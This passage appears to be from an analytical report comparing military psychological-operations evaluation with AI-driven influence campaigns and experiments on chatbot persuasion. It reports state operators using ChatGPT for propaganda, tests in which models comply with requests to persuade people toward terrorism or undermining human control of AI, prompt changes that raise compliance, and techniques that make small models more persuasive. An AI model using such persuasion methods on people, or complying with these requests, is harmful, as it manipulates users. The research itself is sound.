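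A panel of experts reads the draft and predicts how the audience will react. Its members have studied the audience and, preferably, lived in its country recently. The Army calls the panel the simplest and most frequently used method, although the preferred method is to ask the audience itself.

These substitutes fail in different ways. Experts may be guessing, and the Army accepts their reports only to the extent that they can identify with the audience. Prisoners know the slang and fears of the men they left behind, but they have already surrendered, so they may have been easier to persuade. They are also no longer under fire, and they depend on their captors for food. The Army warns that a former member's conditions will not be exactly the same as a current member's, and wants interviewers to tell prisoners to answer as they personally feel. That instruction might reduce flattery, but it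 does not remove the other differences between prisoners and soldiers who are still fighting.

How much this matters depends on what the prisoner is asked. He can reliably report that a word is wrong or a picture insulting, but it is much harder for him to know whether the picture would get his old company to walk across a minefield.

In *The 13th Psychological Operations Battalion (EPW)*, Noll (1993) describes commanding the only PSYOP battalion with a prisoner-of-war mission, which pretested and posttested material on captured Iraqis during the 1991 war. The deployment plan gave him 32 soldiers to cover five camps, with a staff of seven and teams of five, although the unit had trained with teams of 12 to 15. The battalion had prepared for a war in Europe. It searched the region around its base for Arabic speakers and found one, a warrant officer who had learned the language 16 years earlier.

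Noll's soldiers also helped to control the camps. They used backpack loudspeakers to calm disturbances and advised the military police on managing prisoners. An Iraqi who told one of them a leaflet was stupid was therefore criticising the people who helped to run his camp. Noll states openly that the paper's purpose is to persuade the Army to keep the battalion. This is a reason to want other evidence that the testing worked, though not to doubt that it happened.

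AI developers use stand-ins too. To find out whether a companion chatbot exploits lonely people, they may test it on paid volunteers or have another model play the lonely user. But volunteers know the study will end, and a simulated user has no empty time that it needs to fill. A threat model should record who the stand-ins were, whom they represented, and how the two differed.

### What counts as a sign of success

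After the message goes out, soldiers can repeat the same surveys and panels as a posttest. They also look for the impact indicators on the worksheet. The U.S. Army classes these as positive if they favour the objective and negative if they go against it. It also classes them as direct if they are the wanted behaviour itself and indirect if they only suggest it.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
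| Positive | More enemy soldiers surrender after a campaign urging them to | The enemy jams the broadcasts or punishes people who hold leaflets |
| Negative | Fewer soldiers defect despite a massive campaign | Voter registration falls 5 percent during a campaign to get people to vote |

The Army lists jamming and punishment as indirect indicators without saying whether they suggest success or failure. Counting them as signs of success assumes that the enemy interferes because the messages are working, but a nervous government might ban leaflets that nobody believes.

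Direct indicators are more reliable evidence of what people did, but they do not show why. The Army is inconsistent about how to establish the cause. It says that if a message calls for a specific action and people take it, the message was "probably the direct cause". But it also requires soldiers to be able to show that no other factor motivated the action, and gives no procedure for doing so. In 2010, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined an impact indicator as an event or change that "represents an effect of a psychological operations activity". Under that definition, nobody can call a surrender an impact indicator until they know that PSYOP caused it, which is what the indicator was meant to help them find out.

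Soldiers also have to separate what they did from what it achieved. A measure of performance counts their own activity, such as leaflets dropped. A measure of effectiveness tracks a change in the audience or its situation that matters to the objective. Holzmann and O'Connell describe a team that hands out handbills asking people to report crimes to an emergency number, 500 in each of two cities every Wednesday for a month. The team then reports 4,000 handbills as its measure of effectiveness, although nobody knows whether anyone read them.

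The boundary depends on the objective. Holzmann and O'Connell list calls to a tip line as a measure of performance, but a message advertising the line is meant to prompt those calls. For such a message, it would make more sense to count the calls as behaviour, and then to ask how many callers had seen the message and how many gave useful information.

The Army wants planners to set these measures before the campaign starts, so that intelligence staff know what to collect. It warns that an evaluation may take weeks or longer. According to Holzmann and O'Connell, teams often write good measures but make no plan to gather the data. Commanders want quick results and funding has to be justified, so some teams skew their indicators or claim credit for changes unrelated to their messages.

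AI developers can easily confuse the same two measures. The number of manipulative sentences in a chatbot's transcripts is a measure of performance, and a change in what its users believe or do is a measure of effectiveness. A developer who reports only that number could overlook a model that manipulates rarely but successfully.

### From 55 to 70 percent

The U.S. Army explains baselines with an example in which the objective is "TA votes". In the example, 55 percent of the target audience (TA) voted last year and 70 percent voted this year. The Army treats the rise as a positive impact indicator and describes it as an increase of 15 percent, but it is an increase of 15 percentage points, or 27 percent over the baseline.

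A baseline shows that turnout changed, but the campaign may not be the reason. Perhaps the race was closer this year, or the roads were safer. Suppose that a comparable district received no messages and that turnout there rose from 50 to 62 percent, a gain of 12 points. Something other than the campaign produced those 12 points, and it probably affected the first district as well. The campaign can then claim only the difference:

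(70 − 55) − (62 − 50) = 15 − 12 = 3 points

The comparison removes four-fifths of the apparent effect. If turnout in the comparison district had risen by 20 points, the estimated effect would be minus 5 points, which would suggest that the campaign had kept people at home even though turnout rose from 55 to 70 percent. An indicator can therefore improve even when a campaign did harm, or worsen when the campaign helped by slowing a decline.

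The calculation assumes that turnout would have changed by the same amount in both districts without the messages. The 3-point estimate is too low if the broadcasts also reached the comparison district, and it may be too high if soldiers guarded the polling stations only in the first district. If the turnout figures came from surveys of 400 people in each district each year, the margin of error on the estimate would be more than 9 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero.

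The Army's chapter calls for a baseline but not for a comparison group. Holzmann and O'Connell criticize weak measurement but also leave out a comparison group. They imagine McDonald's advertising a children's meal across the American South and comparing sales in Florida before and after. Without sales figures from somewhere the advertisements didn't run, McDonald's could credit the campaign with an increase that had another cause, such as a good summer for sales.

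### Leaflets to German soldiers

The Allies dropped and fired surrender leaflets at German troops throughout the campaign in western Europe. The best known was a safe-conduct pass, signed by General Eisenhower, that promised good treatment to whoever carried it. Allied interrogators questioned prisoners about their morale and the propaganda they had seen.

Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016) summarises two explanations of why so many Germans kept fighting a war they were plainly losing. Peter Weidenreich, writing during the war and drawing on interrogations, credited a mixture of comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler. Shils and Janowitz (1948), in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, attributed a soldier's willingness to fight mainly to his primary group, the few men around him who gave him companionship and respect.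 They concluded that Nazi convictions sustained the army's unity "only to a very slight extent".

Shils and Janowitz thought a soldier's ties to his company explained much of why he responded to one appeal and not another. If they were right, a leaflet attacking Hitler was misdirected, because it argued against a belief that did little to keep the reader at his post. Their view fits the Army's later advice against targeting primary groups, and a squad under fire must be one of the hardest of these to reach.

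Their theory also suggests that a surrender leaflet should work best after the fighting has scattered the squad. A soldier alone in a cellar has no comrades to let down and good reason to think about food and safety. But the shelling that scattered his squad is also a reason to surrender, so an interviewer who finds the leaflet in his pocket cannot tell how much the leaflet and the shelling each contributed.

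Prisoners may also have been unrepresentative of the soldiers still fighting. If small-group loyalty kept men fighting, the men who surrendered probably came more often from groups that had already broken up. Their views on which leaflet worked would then apply much more to isolated men than to the intact squads that the Allies most needed to influence. Shils and Janowitz also relied heavily on prisoners, so their conclusion is open to the same doubt.

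### Twenty-nine million leaflets

Many of the Iraqis pictured in the mass surrenders of the 1991 Gulf War were holding leaflets above their heads, according to Mother Jones' *Conquering Minds* (1996). Psywarrior's *The 4th Psychological Operations Group (Airborne)*, a page on an enthusiasts' website, counts 29.1 million leaflets in the campaign. About 12.4 million dealt with surrender, 6.6 million with the inevitability of defeat, 4.7 million with Saddam Hussein's responsibility for the war, and 1.9 million with abandoning equipment or fleeing. Aircraft flew 110 sorties to deliver more than 100 designs, according to Psywarrior's *Gulf War Leaflets*.

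Those are all measures of performance. With about 300,000 Iraqi troops in the area, they come to nearly a hundred leaflets per man.

The Independent reports 87,000 surrenders and, citing captured Iraqi officers, 153,000 desertions before the ground war began. Other counts of the surrenders are as low as 69,000. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, an article by PSYOP specialists, says the messages "persuaded approximately 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert", and also persuaded more than 17,000 soldiers to defect and more than 87,000 to surrender. The percentage is uncertain, since 153,000 deserters would be about half of an army of 300,000. These figures also count everyone who left, so they don't show how many left because of the leaflets.

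The most specific evidence comes from interviews with prisoners. Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* reports that 98 percent of them had seen or held leaflets and had done what the leaflets urged, while 58 percent had heard the radio broadcasts and trusted them. The claim that prisoners did what the leaflets urged is nearly circular, because the leaflets urged soldiers to surrender and everyone in the sample had surrendered.

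The same page also states that leaflets reached about 98 percent of all 300,000 troops. Put together with the 87,000 surrenders, the two figures give a surprising result:

| | Saw a leaflet | Did not see one |
|---|---|---|
| All troops | 294,000 | 6,000 |
| Surrendered | 85,260 | 1,740 |
| Share who surrendered | 29% | 29% |

Taken at face value, the campaign's own statistics show no connection between seeing a leaflet and surrendering, but this does not prove that the leaflets failed. Nobody could survey the men who had died or gone home, so most likely someone applied the prisoners' 98 percent to the whole army. If so, there is no information about those men, and no way to tell whether leaflets made surrender more likely.

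The Army's sample questionnaire on safe-conduct passes, printed in the 2003 manual, would make this problem worse. The first question is whether the prisoner has ever seen the pass, and if he says no, the interviewer stops. The interviewer therefore learns nothing more from the men who surrendered without seeing the pass, although they are the ones who could show what happened without it.

Bombing is the other major obstacle to measuring the leaflets' effect, because the coalition combined the two. According to Psywarrior, one of the most effective tactics was to warn a particular unit that it would be bombed within 24 hours unless it surrendered. The U.S. Air Force explains in a history of such operations that the strikes then confirmed the warnings, so that Iraqis would believe later threats. This probably made both the leaflets and the bombing more effective, but it also means that the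 units with the most reason to remember a leaflet often had the most reason to fear being bombed.

Prisoners' explanations do not separate the effect of leaflets from the effect of bombing. Psywarrior's *Leaflets of Operation Desert Shield* describes an Iraqi officer who said that he had surrendered because of the B-52 strikes. When told that B-52s had never hit his unit, he answered, "but I saw one that had been attacked." A leaflet might have convinced him that his unit was next, or seeing the wreckage might have been enough.

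The best argument that the leaflets worked is that many prisoners were carrying them even though the penalty for possession was death. Colonel Jeffrey Jones, quoted on Psywarrior, mentions one man who reportedly arrived at a camp with 345. These prisoners must have thought the leaflets were worth the risk. But a man who had already decided to surrender would also want a leaflet, because it had instructions for surrendering without getting shot, such as removing the magazine from his rifle and slinging the weapon over his left shoulder. The leaflet may have saved his life, but his carrying it doesn't show that it persuaded him to surrender.

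Much of this campaign was also coercion in the sense used earlier. "Surrender or we will bomb you" works through a threat that the speaker can carry out. A chatbot that flatters or hurries its users cannot carry out such a threat, so even perfect data on the campaign would reveal little about it.

Planners could have measured the leaflets' effect by pairing similar Iraqi units under similar bombardment, randomly choosing one of each pair to receive leaflets, and comparing the surrenders. A commander who believed that leaflets saved lives would understandably have refused to withhold them, though he might have agreed to send them to half the units a week before the rest. AI researchers face fewer such obstacles, and Google DeepMind has already run a randomised study of manipulation with 10,101 people.

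### Later assessments and the case for partial evidence

Without an experiment, the next best approach is to compare wars. Hosmer's RAND study, *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars 1941-1991* (1996), does this using interrogations of prisoners and deserters and other records from Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. Three conditions consistently led to mass surrender and desertion: sustained and effective attack, the food shortages that resulted, and a ground assault that came while morale was collapsing. Intense or well-made PSYOP did not necessarily do so, nor did heavy casualties or low morale at the outset.

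The differences between the wars support this reading. In Korea, surrenders stopped once United Nations forces ended their effective combat pressure. In Vietnam, communist troops had enough to eat and did not face sustained attack, and relatively few surrendered or defected. Hosmer also finds that German behaviour in the Second World War fit the pattern. In the Gulf, however, small-unit cohesion worked against the Iraqi leadership, perhaps because men who trusted one another could agree to leave together. That complicates the lesson of 1948, because a close-knit group can lead a soldier to leave the fight as well as to stay in it.

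Three or four wars are a small sample, and they differed in terrain, politics and much else. The Air Force, which had an obvious interest in what bombing could achieve, also paid for the study. Still, Hosmer draws the modest conclusion that leaflets might do little alone but a good deal against an army already close to collapse, and advises commanders to combine PSYOP with air attacks.

The Army's 2004 evaluation of Afghanistan and Iraq judged the results of PSYOP both poor and possibly exaggerated. One would expect exaggeration given the pressures that Holzmann and O'Connell describe. They add that teams file their reports in folders that nobody opens again, so later teams learn nothing from failures. As an example of better practice, they cite a testing detachment in Afghanistan, where civilian behavioural scientists ran surveys and did their best work when fully integrated with the intelligence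 staff.

Such verdicts are hard to check, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. According to Psywarrior's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, aircraft had dropped more than 33 million leaflets by the time coalition ground forces paused to resupply, more than in the entire 1991 war. Far fewer Iraqis surrendered than in 1991, but many of the messages told soldiers to stay at home or slip away, and thousands disappeared from the battlefield. Counting only prisoners would understate the campaign's success if the messages persuaded those men to leave, but they may have simply run from the tanks, in which case counting them would overstate it.

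A Colonel Dunbar told The Independent that psychological operations "do not win wars alone" but act as a force multiplier that saves lives. The U.S. Army goes further and tells planners to warn commanders that PSYOP without supporting actions "will not be successful". Defenders of PSYOP can reasonably argue that it needs this support, but then they can't credit the messages with every man who deserted.

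They can also argue that incomplete evidence is still useful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect evaluations to show trends and help staff decide whether to adjust a series or keep it. A commander choosing between two leaflets does not need to know exactly how many surrenders either will cause. If prisoners say they misread one and kept the other, the commander has enough evidence to choose. Leaflets are also cheap compared with bombing, so even a small chance that they save lives can justify dropping them.

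An AI developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release needs to estimate how many users acted against their own interests because of it. This requires a comparison group, to show how many would have done so anyway. Interviews might show which replies users found convincing, which would help someone who wanted to make the chatbot more persuasive, but they can't replace a comparison group for estimating harm.

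## States and armed forces that use language models for influence

A government that uses a language model for propaganda fits the military doctrine better than any other AI case, because people still choose the objective and the audience. The model does some of the remaining work, which in the documented cases of 2025 and 2026 was mostly writing, translating and editing. People had to get the text in front of an audience themselves, and they often failed.

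### What operators asked ChatGPT to do

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence and looks for matching posts online. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attempts potentially linked with Russia and Iran. In February 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered two Russian operations and a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two Chinese networks. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign built around a supposed research institute.

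| Operation | What ChatGPT did | What people or other tools did | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" (China) | Edited status reports; refused to plan a campaign | Planned, posted and harassed critics, with some help from other AI models | Very low for most posts; some harassment may have worked |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (China) | Wrote comments, made images, wrote code for handling accounts, edited work reports | Chose the topics and false identities, ran the accounts | Little or no engagement |
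| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Wrote comments in several languages, drew cartoons, edited work reports | Chose the themes, ran the accounts | Little or no engagement |
| "Fish Food" (Russia) | Wrote and translated posts, edited proposals for campaigns in Africa | Supplied accounts on X and Telegram, some with large followings | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch |
| "No Bell" (Russia) | Wrote long articles and social media posts | A manager corrected drafts; someone placed articles with news sites | Few followers on Facebook, but African news sites ran the articles |
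| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Wrote promotional posts and replies, made logos, summarised channels | Built the website and filled it with copied research | Few views for most posts; 10,000–20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels |

Operators used ChatGPT most often for product development, the fourth of the seven phases. Those who prompted in Chinese or Russian got comments in English, German or Italian. Operators promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. People still seem to have approved the text. In No Bell, for example, the user pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian from someone they described as their manager.

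In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The proposed plan had six parts, including complaints from fake foreign residents and an attempt to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with five of the six parts. The operators could plan the campaign themselves or use another model.

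The campaign against Takaichi seems to have achieved very little. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. OpenAI found one YouTube channel where no video about her had more than four views.

The same user described a much larger programme, with 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. One unit reported making over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3 percent) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

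Some of the tactics were coercive, and views and shares are a poor measure of those because a threat can work even if only one person sees it. According to the user, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements broke the law, and had spread a fake obituary of another dissident with pictures of a gravestone. The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up, but OpenAI could not fully check this. Three of the targeted accounts were still active at the end of November 2025.

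### Reach depended on the accounts

The Fish Food case is close to a natural experiment on why some posts spread. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827.

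OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI having written the tweets. Follower counts could explain much of the gap in views, since the larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Wording, timing or luck could account for the rest. But AI wrote all six tweets, so comparing them cannot show whether people would have written better or worse ones.

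In the doctrine's terms, the tweets differed mainly in accessibility. Language models have made it easy to write a line of persuasion in almost any language, but an account that people already follow is still hard to build and expensive to buy. A threat model based only on how well a language model writes would leave out the difficulty of reaching an audience.

OpenAI grades every campaign in the table except the "cyber special operations" on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the material spreads. The two Chinese networks in the June report scored 1, meaning they stayed on one platform and did not break out. The No Bell campaign reached the low end of 4 because African news sites published its articles. Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, who does not appear to exist.

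A high score on this scale is not evidence that a campaign persuaded anyone, just as the number of people who picked up a leaflet does not show how many surrendered. None of OpenAI's case studies includes an audience survey or a comparison group, so they cannot show whether the campaigns changed anyone's beliefs.

The Burke Institute campaign relied more on borrowed authority than on AI. Its website listed famous academics as experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site attributed to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some with the wrong author. ChatGPT wrote posts that sent people to this material, and on their own those posts would have looked like ordinary advertising for a think tank.

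OpenAI's cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI can see what people do with its own models but not what they do with open-weights models run on their own computers. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement said that teams in their province had experimented with two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Operators who avoid ChatGPT may be more careful and perhaps more successful. OpenAI also had a stake in the June report, because accounts connected to one of the networks had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

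### GoLaxy's promises and its problems

GoLaxy is a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked its internal documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

A PSYOP officer would recognize the functions in the company's pitch for its "GoPro" propaganda system. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) lists four: tracking political events and opinion, identifying targets, generating content for them, and distributing it through hundreds of fake accounts. The listed clients include Unit 61716, which is responsible for the Chinese military's psychological operations against Taiwan.

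GoLaxy claims to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. The U.S. Army would call the opinion leaders key communicators. For Taiwan, the company planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective ones. The four categories are a crude guide to susceptibility because they describe people's positions but not which arguments might persuade them.

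It is much less clear how much of this GoLaxy did. Press accounts disagree even about a project to have at least 100 virtual characters talk to target audiences in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. The Online Citizen describes the project as a plan, while the Taipei Times (2026) reports that the characters "were created".

Goldstein and Benson think AI propaganda is already a threat. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Benson argues the old limits of cost, scale and human labour "no longer apply". Goldstein is a little more careful in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, describing the personas as "in theory, tailored to the individual".

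The caution seems right, because most of the documents with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023 and so are weak evidence about what GoLaxy could do with the language models of 2025. The company's website later advertised its use of DeepSeek, but The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election work.

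Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed the documents and attributed only four social media accounts to GoLaxy with confidence. The company may have others that nobody has found. But *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund study of the Chinese industry, concludes that the known accounts were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing. Most systems in the industry still depended on human operators.

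The documents also suggest that GoLaxy was short of money and struggled to create fake personas on Facebook. These admissions are more believable than the boasts, because a company trying to impress its backers has little reason to invent such problems. Western platforms look for groups of accounts that behave alike, so each persona has to be managed separately, and a model that writes faster does not remove that work.

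The documents describe few completed efforts. In one, during China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for the government's pandemic policies. The campaign seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change those policies.

### What the US military wants

American plans to use AI for influence are easier to document than actual use. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports that U.S. Special Operations Command hoped to use machine learning to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". This is evidence that the command wanted to acquire such tools, but it may never have done so.

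RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), based on expert interviews and a workshop, describes the possible uses in more detail. Models could analyse social media and identify key people, draft products and test messages, then help broadcast them and assess the results. These uses cover nearly all of the seven phases, with the obvious exception of approval.

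RAND argues that AI "force-multiplies a host of existing capabilities" rather than giving the military a new kind of power, since influence specialists can already study audiences and write messages. It also found little investment, poor coordination, too little training and no department-wide plan. It names one tool that the Army has developed, Ghost Machine, which lets operators use cheap technology to mimic, target and influence enemy soldiers. The tool's existence does not show that the Army has used it in an operation.

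RAND's claim that generative AI can "dramatically improve" assessment needs more support than expert opinion. A model could help analysts by sorting a million posts by topic in an afternoon, but it would not supply the comparison group that evaluations of the 1991 surrender leaflets lacked.

RAND also quotes a 2022 joint manual that counts "automated systems" among the "relevant actors" whose behaviour can affect an operation, although it defines a target audience as an individual or group. The broader category is useful for AI threat models, as the Chinese campaign against dissidents shows. Operators said they had provoked a dissident called Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies to trigger the platform's automated moderation. His account was under restriction in late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were responsible.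 If the operators' account is true, they got his account restricted by influencing software, without having to persuade any of his followers.

### The 2023 forecast

Researchers had tried to predict this before ChatGPT existed. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but unsure exactly how. Their paper, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. (The lead author, Josh Goldstein, is not the Brett Goldstein who published the GoLaxy documents.)

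They were right about the usefulness and about hired firms. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Rybar drafted a list of services for sale, and one of its proposals had an annual budget of up to $600,000. This market existed before language models made text cheaper to produce. GoLaxy was selling software for monitoring public opinion in 2009, and Ohlberg credits a 2016 Chinese government directive with boosting demand.

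The forecast that campaigns would become easier to scale has only partly come true. Models have eased the shortage of Chinese staff who write well in foreign languages, and operators can generate comments in bulk. But hundreds of people still work on the Chinese police operations, and accounts remain scarce.

Goldstein and colleagues also expected propaganda to become harder to discover. Investigators had often caught campaigns because many accounts posted identical text, and a model can word every post differently. They did not emphasize that using a commercial model can also make a campaign easier to discover, because the company that runs the model has a record of the operator's prompts. OpenAI exposed several campaigns by matching such records to public posts. Some operators removed dashes to disguise the text, which left a garbled sentence in one article on a Ghanaian website. The prediction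 may still hold for campaigns that run models on their own machines.

The most novel tactic in the forecast was a chatbot that talks to people one at a time. The clearest example in OpenAI's reports comes from a fraud ring, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men and sent those who clicked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The ring then used human workers and automated messages to press the men for payments on Telegram. None of the state-linked campaigns was as elaborate. The Burke Institute's operators came closest when they used ChatGPT to write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, typically asking them to follow the institute's channel.

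Goldstein and colleagues thought that models might also write more persuasive messages than propagandists who know little about their audience. These campaigns don't show whether this is true, because too few people saw most of the messages and nobody measured what readers believed afterwards.

### Whether models refuse to persuade

A developer could make such campaigns harder by training its models to refuse. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published through the safety research group FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested how often models refuse. They instructed a model to persuade someone of a statement, supplied that person's opening reply, such as an objection, and checked whether the model tried. Topics ranged from "cake is better than pie" to recruitment for terrorism.

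This measures how often a model tries to persuade people (propensity), not how often it changes their minds (efficacy). Testing efficacy on the most harmful topics would require trying to talk real people into terrorism.

The first round, in August 2025, covered twelve models from five providers. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many complied when told to persuade someone else to commit it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion on nearly all controversial and conspiratorial topics. They made fewer attempts on plainly harmful topics, but even the model with the fewest attempts tried in about a quarter of cases.

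The later round, published in February 2026, tested newer models and found that compliance had risen for some companies' models and fallen for others'. On plainly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies can therefore build models that refuse these requests, but a newer model can refuse less often than its predecessor.

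Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion about 90 percent of the time with low reasoning effort and about 25 percent with high effort. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the prompt, one saying that this was a research study and one telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, the rate was 75 percent. Comparing models on this test therefore requires knowing which prompt and settings produced each score.

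GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI, up from almost none in the earlier round.

Refusing requests on extreme topics would do little to stop most of the state campaigns, because their requests looked much more ordinary. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for the Data Center Bandwagon operators, but it wrote their comments about data centres raising electricity bills, some of which drew on genuine news reports. A real American could have posted the same comments honestly, but these were deceptive because operators in China posted them while pretending to be Americans.

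## Does targeting help? Experiments on personalised AI persuasion

American doctrine holds that the more narrowly soldiers define an audience, the more effective their effort will be. This could be true because some people are easier to persuade than others, or more useful once persuaded, so a unit gains by choosing them (selection). It could also be true because an argument built around what particular people need and believe persuades them better than one written for everybody (tailoring). Experiments with language models mostly test tailoring, because researchers usually assign people to topics and messages at random.

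### The 2025 study of political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation, and it averaged 9.4 points.

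Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring. They gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. They also trained a scoring model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies using the same information. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). That is less than a twentieth of the average effect, and no single method added more than 1 point.

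Other changes to the models mattered much more:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A scoring model that picks the most persuasive draft (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same scoring method (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, could be zero |
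| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The gap between their persuasive effects exceeds the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training can also make a small model persuasive. The scoring method raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a laptop.

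The small gain from personalisation needs careful interpretation because the ordinary models also got information about people from the conversation. Someone who objects that a policy costs too much, for example, reveals which argument the model needs to answer. The experiments therefore measured what a file on a person adds to a conversation with them. A leaflet writer, who gets no replies, might gain more from such a file. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) provides some evidence against this. In that study, political messages that GPT-4 wrote using each reader's demographic details had no statistically significant advantage over messages written without them.

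### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight prompts, each with a different strategy. The prompt to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Two others resemble audience research. "Moral reframing" fits the argument to the listener's values, and "deep canvassing" begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Both were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

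The number of checkable claims in a conversation seems to explain much of this. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation between experimental conditions. But the researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies.

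*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later came closer to testing the cause by limiting some models to replies about as short and slow as those of champion debaters. The number of claims the models made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by more than their ratings of how well the model understood them. This supports the explanation based on claims, although the restriction also changed length and speed.

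The more persuasive models were often less accurate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model with web search, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30 percent were inaccurate, so a participant would have seen six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in a typical condition.

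The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. The stronger evidence for this is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

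Listeners have trouble noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. Most people also can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and if they are impressed mainly by the quantity, even facts and statistics bypass their judgement.

### Why other experiments found larger gains

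In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about tailoring. In four studies with 1,788 participants, they used OpenAI's models to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. For example, extraverts tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" to one written for someone "reserved and quiet".

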